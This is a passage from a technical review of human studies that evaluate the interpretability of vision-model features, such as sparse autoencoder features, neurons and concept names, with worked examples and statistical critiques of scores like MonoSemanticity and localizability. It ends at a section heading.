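Suppose that a feature fires on only three images in the set, two parrots and a ruler, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. All other images have activation 0 and drop out. Let the similarity be 0.7 between the parrots, 0.1 between the first parrot and the ruler, and 0 between the second parrot and the ruler. The weights of these pairs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, so

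MS = (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16) = 0.58 / 1.16 = 0.50.

If the feature fired equally on all three images, every pair would have the same weight and the score would fall to 0.27. The ruler lowers the score less in the first case because the feature responds to it only weakly.

The formula in Pach and colleagues' paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With 50,000 images, this would give the parrot feature a score of less than a billionth. They report scores up to 1.00 and describe the measure as a weighted average, so their results almost certainly come from the version above.

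### Choosing between two sets

To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of units at random from four sources: the neurons in CLIP's last layer, two kinds of SAE trained on that layer, and an SAE trained on SigLIP. For each unit, they found the 16 images in ImageNet's training set that activate it most. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the two units' images in grids side by side and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?"

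Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The 71 workers were paid two cents per answer. The median worker gave 24 answers and the busiest gave 205, about 7% of the 3,000 total. Pach and colleagues counted how often the majority chose the set with the higher MonoSemanticity score. With two options, a score unrelated to human judgment would match the majority half the time.

Agreement rose with the difference between the two scores, as the figures from the appendix show:

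| Difference in score | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

The main text gives 93.5% for the last row instead of 100%. No whole number of pairs out of 63 comes to 93.5% (59 would be 93.7%), so the two figures probably come from slightly different groupings. By either figure, people nearly always agree with the score when the difference is large. When the difference is below 0.1, they agree on 56% of 126 pairs, a result that chance alone would often produce.

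Pach and colleagues report that people agree with the score 79.0% of the time overall, assuming that all score differences from 0 to 0.9 are equally common. They balanced the study to cover this range, but large differences are much rarer in practice. In SAEs like the ones they used on CLIP, scores average about 0.2 with a standard deviation slightly below that, so two randomly chosen features would typically differ by roughly 0.2. For differences of that size, people agree with the score about two thirds of the time. The measure is therefore much better at separating very coherent features from incoherent ones than at ranking ordinary features.

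Majority voting also makes agreement look higher than it would for single workers. If each worker independently agreed with the score 70% of the time, the majority of three would agree with it 78% of the time.

The question combines two properties, similarity and focus. A feature that responds to stripes might have zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings as its top images. These images all contain stripes but don't look much alike, and workers had to decide for themselves which property mattered more. The MonoSemanticity score measures only similarity, so it would probably be low for such a feature even if the feature responded only to stripes.

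Another experiment by Pach and colleagues suggests that broad concepts score lower. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its features in nested groups, on photographs of plants and animals. Features in the three earliest groups, which tended to cover broader categories of species, had average scores of 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.24 in the last group. A feature for all birds can be as monosemantic as a feature for parrots, but its images vary more. A low score may therefore mean that a feature mixes several concepts or that it represents one broad concept. Later studies found that the score does not track other measures of interpretability.

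### The best features and the average ones

The paper's main results table compares SAEs with CLIP's own neurons by the highest score in each layer. The best neuron scores 0.01 in every layer. The best SAE feature scores between 0.57 and 1.00, and it reaches 1.00 in every layer when the SAE is 64 times as wide as the layer. A maximum tends to rise with the number of features even if the typical feature stays the same, so the table may overstate the advantage of wider SAEs.

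The average scores, in the appendix, are far lower. Across layers and widths, the average SAE feature on CLIP scores between 0.03 and 0.23, compared with 0.0135 for neurons. Wider SAEs don't consistently score higher. In the last layer, the average for one type of SAE rises from 0.12 at the smallest width to a peak of 0.19, then falls to 0.13 at the greatest width. Someone who opens an SAE's features at random will mostly find sets of images much less uniform than the close-ups of koalas that Pach and colleagues show as an example of a 0.9 score.

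Some of the perfect scores may come from features that fire on very few images. If a feature fires on only two test images and they are near-duplicates, it scores 1.00 from that one pair. The lowest scores make this more plausible. In the widest SAEs, the worst feature in each layer scores between −0.10 and −0.14. The average cosine similarity among n images can't fall below −1/(n − 1), because vectors can't all point away from each other. An average of −0.14 is therefore possible with at most eight equally active images, so at least some of the lowest scores must come from a handful of images.

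The neurons' scores are also odd because they are almost identical, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004 within a layer, although neurons surely differ in what they respond to. This is probably because a neuron has some value on every image, and rescaling turns most of these values into mid-range weights. If the typical weight is 0.5 and there are 50,000 images, the pairs among the top 16 images contribute less than a millionth of the total weight. The score is then close to the average similarity between any two ImageNet photographs and barely depends on the neuron's top images. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so its score depends only on the images that activate it.

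Part of the gap between neurons and SAE features therefore comes from the formula. The size of the gap also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. When Pach and colleagues used a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, neurons averaged 0.48 and SAE features 0.52 to 0.63.

The workers' answers allow a fairer comparison between features and neurons, because workers saw the top 16 images for both. But Pach and colleagues report only how often workers agreed with the score, not how often they preferred a feature's images to a neuron's. Agreement was high when scores differed widely, and neurons all score near zero. This implies that people find the best SAE features more coherent than neurons, but it is much weaker evidence about the average feature.

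SAEs with more coherent features also reconstruct the embeddings less accurately. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE explained only 31% of the variance in the embeddings. With 50 active features, it explained 75%, and the average score fell to 0.07. Comparing the coherence of different SAEs therefore means little without also comparing how much variance each one explains.

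### Rating features and neurons directly

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, asked people whether features and neurons were interpretable. They trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers: an ordinary image classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into small square patches and processes them together. For each layer, they sampled 640 displays at random from features and neurons. Raters, who didn't know which was which, answered yes (scored as 1), maybe (0.5) or no (0) and gave a brief explanation.

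Because the researchers might have been biased by their experience with such features, they repeated the procedure with 16 students who had no special knowledge of the field. The students, recruited through an online community, each spent about two hours on the task and received the minimum wage. Both groups rated SAE features significantly higher than neurons in every layer. Kim and colleagues show the average scores only in a chart with error bars, and the paper's text does not state the size of the difference.

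This study answers the question that the MonoSemanticity score leaves partly open, since people judged neurons and features from the same kind of display. But the task has no right answers and no chance level. People can find a pattern in almost any group of pictures if they look long enough, and a lenient rater will say yes more often than a strict one. Blind rating protects the comparison between features and neurons, because leniency raises both scores, but an average of, say, 0.7 still doesn't mean that 70% of features have one clear meaning. Mixing in sets of randomly chosen images would show how often participants see a pattern where none exists.

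How the images are displayed also matters. Participants saw the images that activated a unit most, the individual patches with the highest activation, and class labels and other information about the classes connected with the unit. Kim and colleagues found that whole images were often uninformative for early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch. One such feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within one patch. Sixteen full photographs containing such corners would look unrelated, and workers in a study like that of Pach and colleagues would probably judge the set incoherent.

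The class labels may have had the opposite effect in late layers. Even if the images are varied, the label "freight car" gives participants an interpretation to confirm. Participants presumably saw the same information for neurons, so this needn't have favoured SAE features, but the ratings would then reflect the labels as well as the images.

Ratings were generally higher in early and late layers than in the middle. Kim and colleagues attribute this to abstract features in the middle layers, such as the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, which take considerable effort to recognise. A feature that responds to only one thing can therefore get a low rating because the concept is hard to recognise or the participant is impatient.

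### Weaker activations and nameless patterns

All these tests with images show people a feature's strongest examples, which can belong together even when the feature's other images don't. In the study by Pach and colleagues, an SAE four times as wide as CLIP's last layer has 3,072 features, about 20 of which are active per image. The average feature is therefore active on about 0.65% of images, or roughly 8,000 of the 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set. The 16 images that workers saw are about 0.2% of those 8,000.

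For a concept list, the other 99.8% matter more, because a user who decomposes an ordinary photograph will usually see features at moderate strength, not at their maximum. Suppose a feature's top images are all parrots, but it also fires weakly on tropical plants and bright fabrics. It would do very well in an intruder test, but "parrot" would still be a misleading entry in the list for a photograph of a market stall. The MonoSemanticity score counts weaker activations at reduced weight, but the human study can't confirm that part of the score because workers saw only the top images. Tests with new images can reveal such failures if they include examples at different strengths.

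Coherence doesn't guarantee a usable name, either. Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 features by hand and found some whose top images or patches showed a clear pattern that they could not describe concisely. They needed one category for consistent high-level concepts that no single word easily describes, and another for obvious visual similarities that fit none of their other categories. A participant could find the intruder in such a set every time without being able to say what the remaining images share. Automatic labelling doesn't solve this problem if it has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, which may have no entry for something like the space between two objects.

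## Tests of whether people can predict where a feature appears

People can agree that a set of images belongs together and still misread what the images have in common. Someone who sees nine photographs of parrots may conclude that a feature responds to parrots when it responds to red feathers. Prediction tests can catch this mistake because participants must apply their interpretation to a new image. They study images that activate a unit, then either choose which of two new images also activates it or click where they expect it to be active in a new image. Researchers have used the choice task for longer, but in a control experiment from 2026, people sometimes chose correctly without having seen what activates the unit. The click task avoids this problem, but its scores depend on heatmaps that may be wrong.

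### Choosing between two new images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the choice task to study units in GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. Each unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in an image, and the researchers averaged its activation over all positions. The right side of the screen showed nine images that activate the unit strongly, and the left side showed nine that activate it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants clicked on the one they thought would also activate the unit strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and then learned whether they were right.

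The study tested synthetic images, which a computer generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Researchers had long used such images to show what a unit detects. Ten participants with experience of these networks chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images as references, 92% with ordinary photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, compared ways of presenting the images. Participants answered correctly 73% of the time when shown one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when shown nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. The researchers described the strongly activating images to laypeople as a computer program's "favorite images." Experts did no better than these laypeople, so later studies could recruit large numbers of people online.

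Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right image and did not know how they had done it. Three participants said the weakly activating images had played an important part in their decisions. The condition without reference images did not isolate the effect of these images, because it also removed the strongly activating ones.

### Nine models and less extreme images

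Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on a much larger scale. More than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. Two were CLIP models trained on 400 million captioned images.

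Participants scored about 80% on every model when given photographs as references. They scored no higher on any model than on GoogLeNet, and slightly lower on some of the newest, although the models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that increasing model size or training data does not make individual neurons easier to understand. In the two CLIP models, neurons in later layers were clearly easier to understand than those in earlier layers, but most of the other models showed no substantial trend of this kind.

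These scores come from the most extreme images. The researchers repeated the task for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with the same reference images but less extreme new ones. Scores fell sharply when the new images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Some units that were easy with extreme images were no longer easy with moderate ones. Participants evidently understood the strongest examples much better than the unit's general behaviour.

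The same percentiles would not work for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The average feature in Pach and colleagues' SAE is active on fewer than 1% of images, so an image at its 99th percentile would not activate it. To make the task harder for such a feature, researchers would have to rank only the images on which it is active.

### Dictionary features compared with neurons

Zimmermann and colleagues tested only neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, adapted the task to compare neurons with features from a learned dictionary. They recruited 481 people online for three experiments, and 392 of them completed the task and passed the checks. Each participant judged only neurons or only features.

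The researchers used two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and chose 80 neurons from each. For every neuron, they found the 300 images that activate it most and decomposed the activations of the neuron's whole layer on those images. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the table of activations A by a product,

A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D,

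where D holds ten directions and Z gives the strength of each direction in each image. From the ten, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. Each neuron thus had one feature as its counterpart. In ResNet50 the two kinds of unit influenced the classifier's output about equally, and in VGG16 the features had slightly more influence.

The first experiment followed the original task and revealed a weakness in it. If a neuron responds to fish scales, its strongest images show fish and its weakest might show dogs. A participant can then pick the new photograph of a fish without noticing the scales. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore looked for weak images in the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones, or in the nearest broader category if there were too few.

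| Experiment | Features | Neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

Participants did significantly better with features in all three experiments. If people had been exploiting the difference between fish and dogs, matching the categories should have lowered both ResNet50 scores, but the score for features rose slightly. Either few participants had relied on this shortcut or the matching had not removed it. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and judged the control only partly successful.

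They also report that features have a larger advantage in deeper layers, but they give this trend as correlations between a unit's score and its depth, not as scores for each layer. For features, the correlation was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16, so depth accounts for about an eighth of the variation in scores. For neurons, it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. But a significant correlation for features and a non-significant one for neurons don't establish that the two correlations differ. With about 80 units of each kind, 0.38 and 0.24 could easily differ by chance. The data support the claim that deeper features are easier to recognise better than the claim that their lead over neurons grows.

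The choice between neurons and features also affected the comparison of the two models. Judged by neurons, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equal (76.2% and 77.1%), but judged by features, ResNet50 was significantly ahead. A possible reason is that ResNet50 spreads each feature over more neurons, so that single neurons give a poorer picture of what it has learned. The researchers measured this with an index that runs from 0 to 1,

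H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where x lists the feature's n coordinates, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the length of the vector. A feature that uses one neuron out of four has H = 1. One that uses two equally has H = 0.59, and one that uses all four equally has H = 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Colin and colleagues cautiously call ResNet50's representations "potentially more superposed", meaning that the network may store more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

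These experiments are good evidence that decomposition produces units whose images people recognise more easily. They are less direct evidence about SAEs, because the researchers built a separate dictionary of ten directions around each neuron. An SAE uses a single dictionary for all images, and its features may be less clear.

### Correct choices from uninformative images

Two years after that comparison first appeared, much of the same team asked how often people succeed at the choice task without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used two of the models that Zimmermann and colleagues had studied, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept each unit's weak images on the screen but replaced its strongest images with ones ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which reveal little or nothing about what activates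 the unit. If the task measured only understanding, participants should have scored 50%.

Participants scored significantly above 50% on both models. For ResNet-50, 62 participants chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, 46 participants did so in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. They probably did this by elimination. If the weak images all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, participants can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

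The chance level therefore differs between models, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 slightly easier than ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. After subtraction of the new baselines, the order reverses:

ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points
ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

(The paper gives 27 for the second figure.) Colin and colleagues take the reversal as proof that uncorrected scores can mislead.

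Subtraction is only one way to correct for guessing, however. A model with a higher baseline also has less room for improvement. Suppose that participants understand a share k of the units and always choose correctly for those, while for the rest they do as well as in the control, with a success rate of b. The expected score is then k + (1 − k)b, which gives

k = (score − b) / (1 − b).

For ResNet-50, this is 0.23/0.40 = 57.5%, and for ViT-B/32 it is 0.264/0.464 = 56.9%, so by this calculation the two models are practically tied. The baselines and the published ResNet-50 score are each uncertain by about two points. The control shows that the original three-point lead means little, but not that ViT-B/32 is the easier model.

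The same question applies to the comparison of features with neurons, because those three experiments included no condition with uninformative images. If elimination worked better for features than for neurons, it would explain part of the features' lead. The baselines of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 differ by 6.4 points. A difference of that size between features and neurons could explain the whole lead in VGG16, but only part of the 8.9-point lead in ResNet50.

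### Clicking on a feature and describing it

In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that their field has focused almost entirely on methods and has hardly asked whether the models themselves are becoming easier to interpret. To compare whole models as well as explanation methods, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the choice task with two others. Localizability measures how well people can predict where in a new image a feature is active. Semanticity measures how well they can say what the feature represents. Neither task offers two options, so participants cannot find the answer by ruling one out.

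The researchers tested six vision transformers: two supervised classifiers (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B) and four foundation models about the size of ViT-B (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3). They trained an SAE on ImageNet for each model, then selected the three features that mattered most for classifying each of 559 images. Some features were selected for more than one image, so the number of distinct features per model ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

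Participants in both tasks saw the same explanation of a feature: a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image many times and records how strongly the feature responds. Regions that tend to be visible when the response is strong get high values.

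In the localizability task, participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature. The score compares the click with the RISE heatmap of that photograph, which participants did not see. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let m be the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 − 0.5 · (m − p)/m if p < m, and
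s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

Suppose the average lies at percentile 0.70 because most of the image is inactive and a small region is very active. A click at percentile 0.85 is halfway between the average and the maximum, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at percentile 0.35 is halfway between the minimum and the average, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25. A click at the average scores 0.5 whether the feature is active in one spot or across half the image.

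Random clicking does not generally score 0.5 on average, which the researchers treat as the chance level. A click on a random pixel falls below the average with probability m, and its expected score is 0.25 if it does and 0.75 otherwise. The overall expected score is therefore 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.40 in the example and 0.5 only when m is 0.5. Random clicks score lower on heatmaps with a small active region, so scores from different heatmaps are less comparable than the common scale suggests.

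People who don't understand a feature will probably click on the main object rather than at random. Many of the features will be active there because the researchers selected features that matter for classification. A participant could therefore score well above 0.5 without understanding the feature. Colin and colleagues report no version of the click task with uninformative explanations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

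In the semanticity task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. For the match score, they cropped the region around the heatmap's peak in each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to measure how similar the description was to these crops. They call this score "plausibility", although a model computes it without human judgment. Descriptions paired with crops from other features average 0.19 on this score. For the agreement score, a language model measured how similar different participants' descriptions of the same feature were. Neither score shows that a description is right, since several people could write "dog" for a feature that responds only to fur.

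### Results for six models

The team recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table shows the median scores for localizability (multiplied by 100), match and agreement, and the average confidence.

| Model | Localizability | Match | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
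| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability and on both measures of semanticity. In the example above, where the average lies at percentile 0.70, a score of 86 corresponds to a click on a pixel more active than about 92% of the image. CLIP's 79.7 corresponds to 88%, and SigLIP's 71.4 to 83%. People could therefore locate features fairly well in every model, and the differences between models are statistically significant but moderate.

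The researchers describe the foundation models as consistently less interpretable than supervised models of the same size, but ViT-B is the only supervised model of that size in the study. The smaller ViT-S is less than one point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability. Testing a second supervised model of ViT-B's size would show whether ViT-B's lead comes from supervised training or from something particular to that model.

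Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement of the six models. A survey that measured only confidence would have ranked it first, although average confidence varied little between models (3.38 to 3.68).

The match scores are harder to interpret because CLIP both scored the descriptions and was one of the models tested. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. Among the five tested models of equal size, ViT-B ranked first and SigLIP last with every scoring model. CLIP ranked second when it did the scoring itself, but fourth when BLIP, another image-text model, did.

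### Heatmaps and unstable features

The localizability scores depend on the accuracy of the heatmaps, because a participant who clicks in the right place gets a low score if RISE marks the wrong region. The researchers therefore scored the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, a second method that also covers parts of the image but analyses the responses differently. They also checked the dictionaries by training a second SAE for each model from different random starting values and repeating the analysis with only the original features that had a close counterpart in the second SAE.

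| Model | RISE | HSIC | RISE, stable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 |

Colin and colleagues conclude from the second column that the broad order of the models does not depend on RISE. This is true at the extremes, where ViT-B stays first and SigLIP and DINOv2 stay in the last two places. But ViT-B's lead over CLIP shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.6, and ViT-S falls below both CLIP and DINOv3. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.71, which is not significant with six models (p = 0.11). The main finding, that supervised models are easier to interpret, therefore holds only narrowly when the method changes.

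CLIP leads SigLIP by 8.3 points with RISE and by 14.4 with HSIC, but by only 2.1 when the analysis includes only stable features. About half of CLIP's features had no close counterpart in the second SAE, compared with about a quarter of SigLIP's. CLIP's features are probably easier to locate than SigLIP's, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which features the SAE learns in a particular training run.

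### Why some models score higher

The researchers also looked for properties that could explain the ranking. The strongest candidate was locality, the degree to which a feature is active in a confined part of the image. They measured it by applying the index H to the pixels of the RISE heatmaps. Across the six models, locality correlated with localizability (0.91), the match score (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense intuitively, because people can match a small active region to a definite object or texture, but have to guess what the parts of a large one share.

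The correlations are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear, because RISE heatmaps are used both to measure locality and to judge clicks. If the heatmaps are noisier for some models, those models will appear less local and their participants will appear less accurate, even if neither is true. The match score also depends on RISE, because the heatmaps determine the crops. Only the agreement score uses no heatmaps, and its correlation with locality is the weakest of the three (p = 0.048).

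Six models are also very few for a correlation. A coefficient must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and the main analysis contains 27 coefficients, so one or two could pass by chance. The researchers describe the coefficients as Spearman correlations, which compare only ranks, but the reported 0.91 is more likely an ordinary correlation, which a single unusual model can change considerably. With six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can be 0.89 or 0.94 but nothing in between.

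Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on individual neurons and found no reliable relation between how concentrated a neuron's activation was and how well people did in the choice task. Their units and task were different, so the results need not conflict. Colin and colleagues have scores for nearly 6,000 features, so they could check whether the more local features within a single model are easier to find, which would be a much stronger test than comparing six averages.

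A second candidate was agreement with human judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Models that agreed more closely with these judgments scored higher, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset. On another, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and were not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, showed no relation to the scores.

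The team found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on other tasks either, and concluded that the two are largely independent. But for image classification and for dividing an image into labelled regions, the correlations were between −0.48 and −0.77. With only six models, a real trade-off of moderate strength would often produce correlations like these without reaching significance. The data therefore leave open whether more capable models are harder to interpret.

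### From image patches to concept lists

The team trained its SAEs on the vectors for separate image patches, 196 per image for CLIP, so each feature is active at particular places and it is natural to ask where it appears. SpLiCE instead decomposes the single pooled embedding and gives each concept one weight for the whole image, so the score of 79.7 for CLIP does not apply directly to SpLiCE's concept lists.

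The choice task would be easy to adapt to sparse concept explanations. Participants could study photographs in which "beach" has a large weight, then choose which of two new photographs also has a large "beach" weight. The study would also need a version with uninformative images to measure how often participants can choose correctly by elimination alone.

For the click task, researchers would first have to give each concept a location, perhaps by covering parts of the photograph and recording how the concept's weight changes. This is difficult with SpLiCE because it can shift weight between similar words. If covering a strip of sand led it to replace "beach" with "seaside", a heatmap of these changes would mark the sand as essential to "beach", although CLIP still represented almost the same scene. Other concepts, such as "birthday party", have no particular location. Participants could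 reasonably click on the cake, the balloons or the guests, so a low score would be weak evidence that they had misunderstood the concept.

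## Tests of whether a feature's name is right

Participants in the prediction tests studied images, but readers of a concept list see only names, so a wrong name will mislead them even if the feature's images are coherent. Researchers usually check a name by asking people to compare it with the images that activate the feature most. This catches plainly wrong names but misses many that are too broad or too narrow. To catch those, researchers have to sample images from the feature's whole activation range and ask people to mark which ones show the named concept, which takes hundreds of answers per name.

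### How features get their names

The cheapest method compares directions. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used it to build DN-CBM, the concept bottleneck model that explained a melanoma by "magnesium" and "ted". They trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings and took the 20,000 most frequent English words as possible names. If p is a feature's direction in the decoder and T(v) is the text embedding of the word v, the feature's name is the word with the largest

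cos(p, T(v)).

When only one feature is active, the SAE's output points along p, so the method in effect finds the best one-word caption for that output. The method needs no images, but it always returns a word, even when no word in the vocabulary fits.

Rao and colleagues show how much a feature's name depends on the vocabulary. Two of their features got the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges of these kinds. A reader who saw "prague" on a concept list would be unlikely to think of an arch bridge.

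The other common method, which PCBM-ReD uses, has a multimodal language model describe the feature's top images. The model can write any phrase, but the images usually share several properties, so it may describe the wrong one. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys similar methods for text and notes that the descriptions are often too broad and change with the prompt and with the model that writes them.

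### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose 10,000 images include 600 birds, 100 of the birds are parrots, and 30 of the parrots are macaws. A feature is active on exactly the 100 parrots, and most strongly on the macaws. A name's recall is the share of images activating the feature that fit the name. Its precision is the share of images fitting the name that activate the feature.

| Name | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
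|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 600 | 100% | 17% | 0.40 |
| parrot | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| macaw | 30 | 30% | 100% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the correlation between whether the name fits an image and whether the feature is active on it. For rare concepts, this is close to √(precision × recall), so false positives and false negatives both lower it.

If participants see only the 16 images that activate the feature most, and all 16 show macaws, then "macaw", "parrot" and "bird" all fit every image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that rating a name against top images measures only recall. In this example it doesn't even measure recall well, because "macaw" fits every image shown but only 30% of the images on which the feature is active. Participants would have to see other parrots that activate the feature weakly to learn that "macaw"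 is too narrow, and birds that don't activate it to learn that "bird" is too broad.

Letting participants choose between names does not help either, because they may favour the narrower name when the broader one describes the feature better. A careful participant who sees 16 macaws would pick "macaw" over "parrot", even if the feature responds to all parrots.

### The Discover-then-Name study

Rao and colleagues asked 22 respondents in an internal survey to rate the names they had given to features and neurons. The survey covered 15 of the SAE's 8,192 features and 9 of the 1,024 neurons in CLIP's embedding. To choose the features, the researchers ranked them by the cosine similarity between each one's direction and its name, then drew five at random from each of the top 2,000, middle 4,192 and bottom 2,000. They chose the neurons in a similar way.

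For each unit, participants saw its name and 12 images, the four strongest from each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared an understandable concept and whether the name described it accurately. If they found no common concept, they could answer "not applicable" to the question about the name. Participants first saw worked examples of how to use the scale, with "yellow" as a good name for a set of yellow images and "specified" as a name for a set with no clear theme.

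Features were rated more consistent than neurons, and their names were generally more accurate. Rao and colleagues chart both results but give no averages in the text. Consistency also fell as the similarity between direction and name fell. Researchers can compute this similarity for every feature and leave out names below some threshold. The bottom 2,000 features are about a quarter of the dictionary, so if the five sampled from them are typical, a concept list without such a threshold will contain many meaningless words.

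The comparison of names is harder to interpret because the neurons' names came from a different method, CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a neuron's behaviour to a word. The features' advantage may therefore come partly from the naming method. The sample of five features per group is also small, and adding respondents would not have made it more representative.

### Labelling images from the whole range

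Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked people a simpler question. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a name, such as "ground beetle", with 15 images, and selected every image that contained it. They didn't have to judge the neuron at all. The researchers then computed the correlation between the workers' labels and the neuron's activations,

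ρ = (1/N) Σ āᵢc̄ᵢ,

where N is the number of images, āᵢ is the activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the label (1 for present, 0 for absent), both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A name that is too broad or too narrow lowers this score, and strong activations count for more than weak ones.

An exact calculation would cost $600 for a single name, because each answer cost 0.4 cents and each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would need three answers. A small random sample would be cheaper but would rarely contain the concept. Each ImageNet class has 50 images in this set, so a random sample of 180 images would contain no images from a given class 84% of the time.

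The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. An image affects the correlation in proportion to the size of āᵢc̄ᵢ. The activation is available in advance but the label is not, so SigLIP supplies a guess. In the paper's final version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the probability of drawing image i is

qᵢ = 0.8sᵢ + 0.2/N,

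where sᵢ is proportional to |āᵢc̄ᵢ| with SigLIP's guess in place of the label. Each image in the sample then gets the weight (1/N)/qᵢ. If the method draws an image 50 times as often as random sampling would, the image counts one fiftieth as much. And because qᵢ is never below 0.2/N, no weight can exceed 5, which keeps one surprising image from dominating the estimate.

This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. A test in the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* shows that the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the average error with 180 images fell from 68% to 9% of the true correlation. For the 217 neurons whose concepts it recognised little better than chance, the error stayed at 27%.

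### Combining unreliable answers

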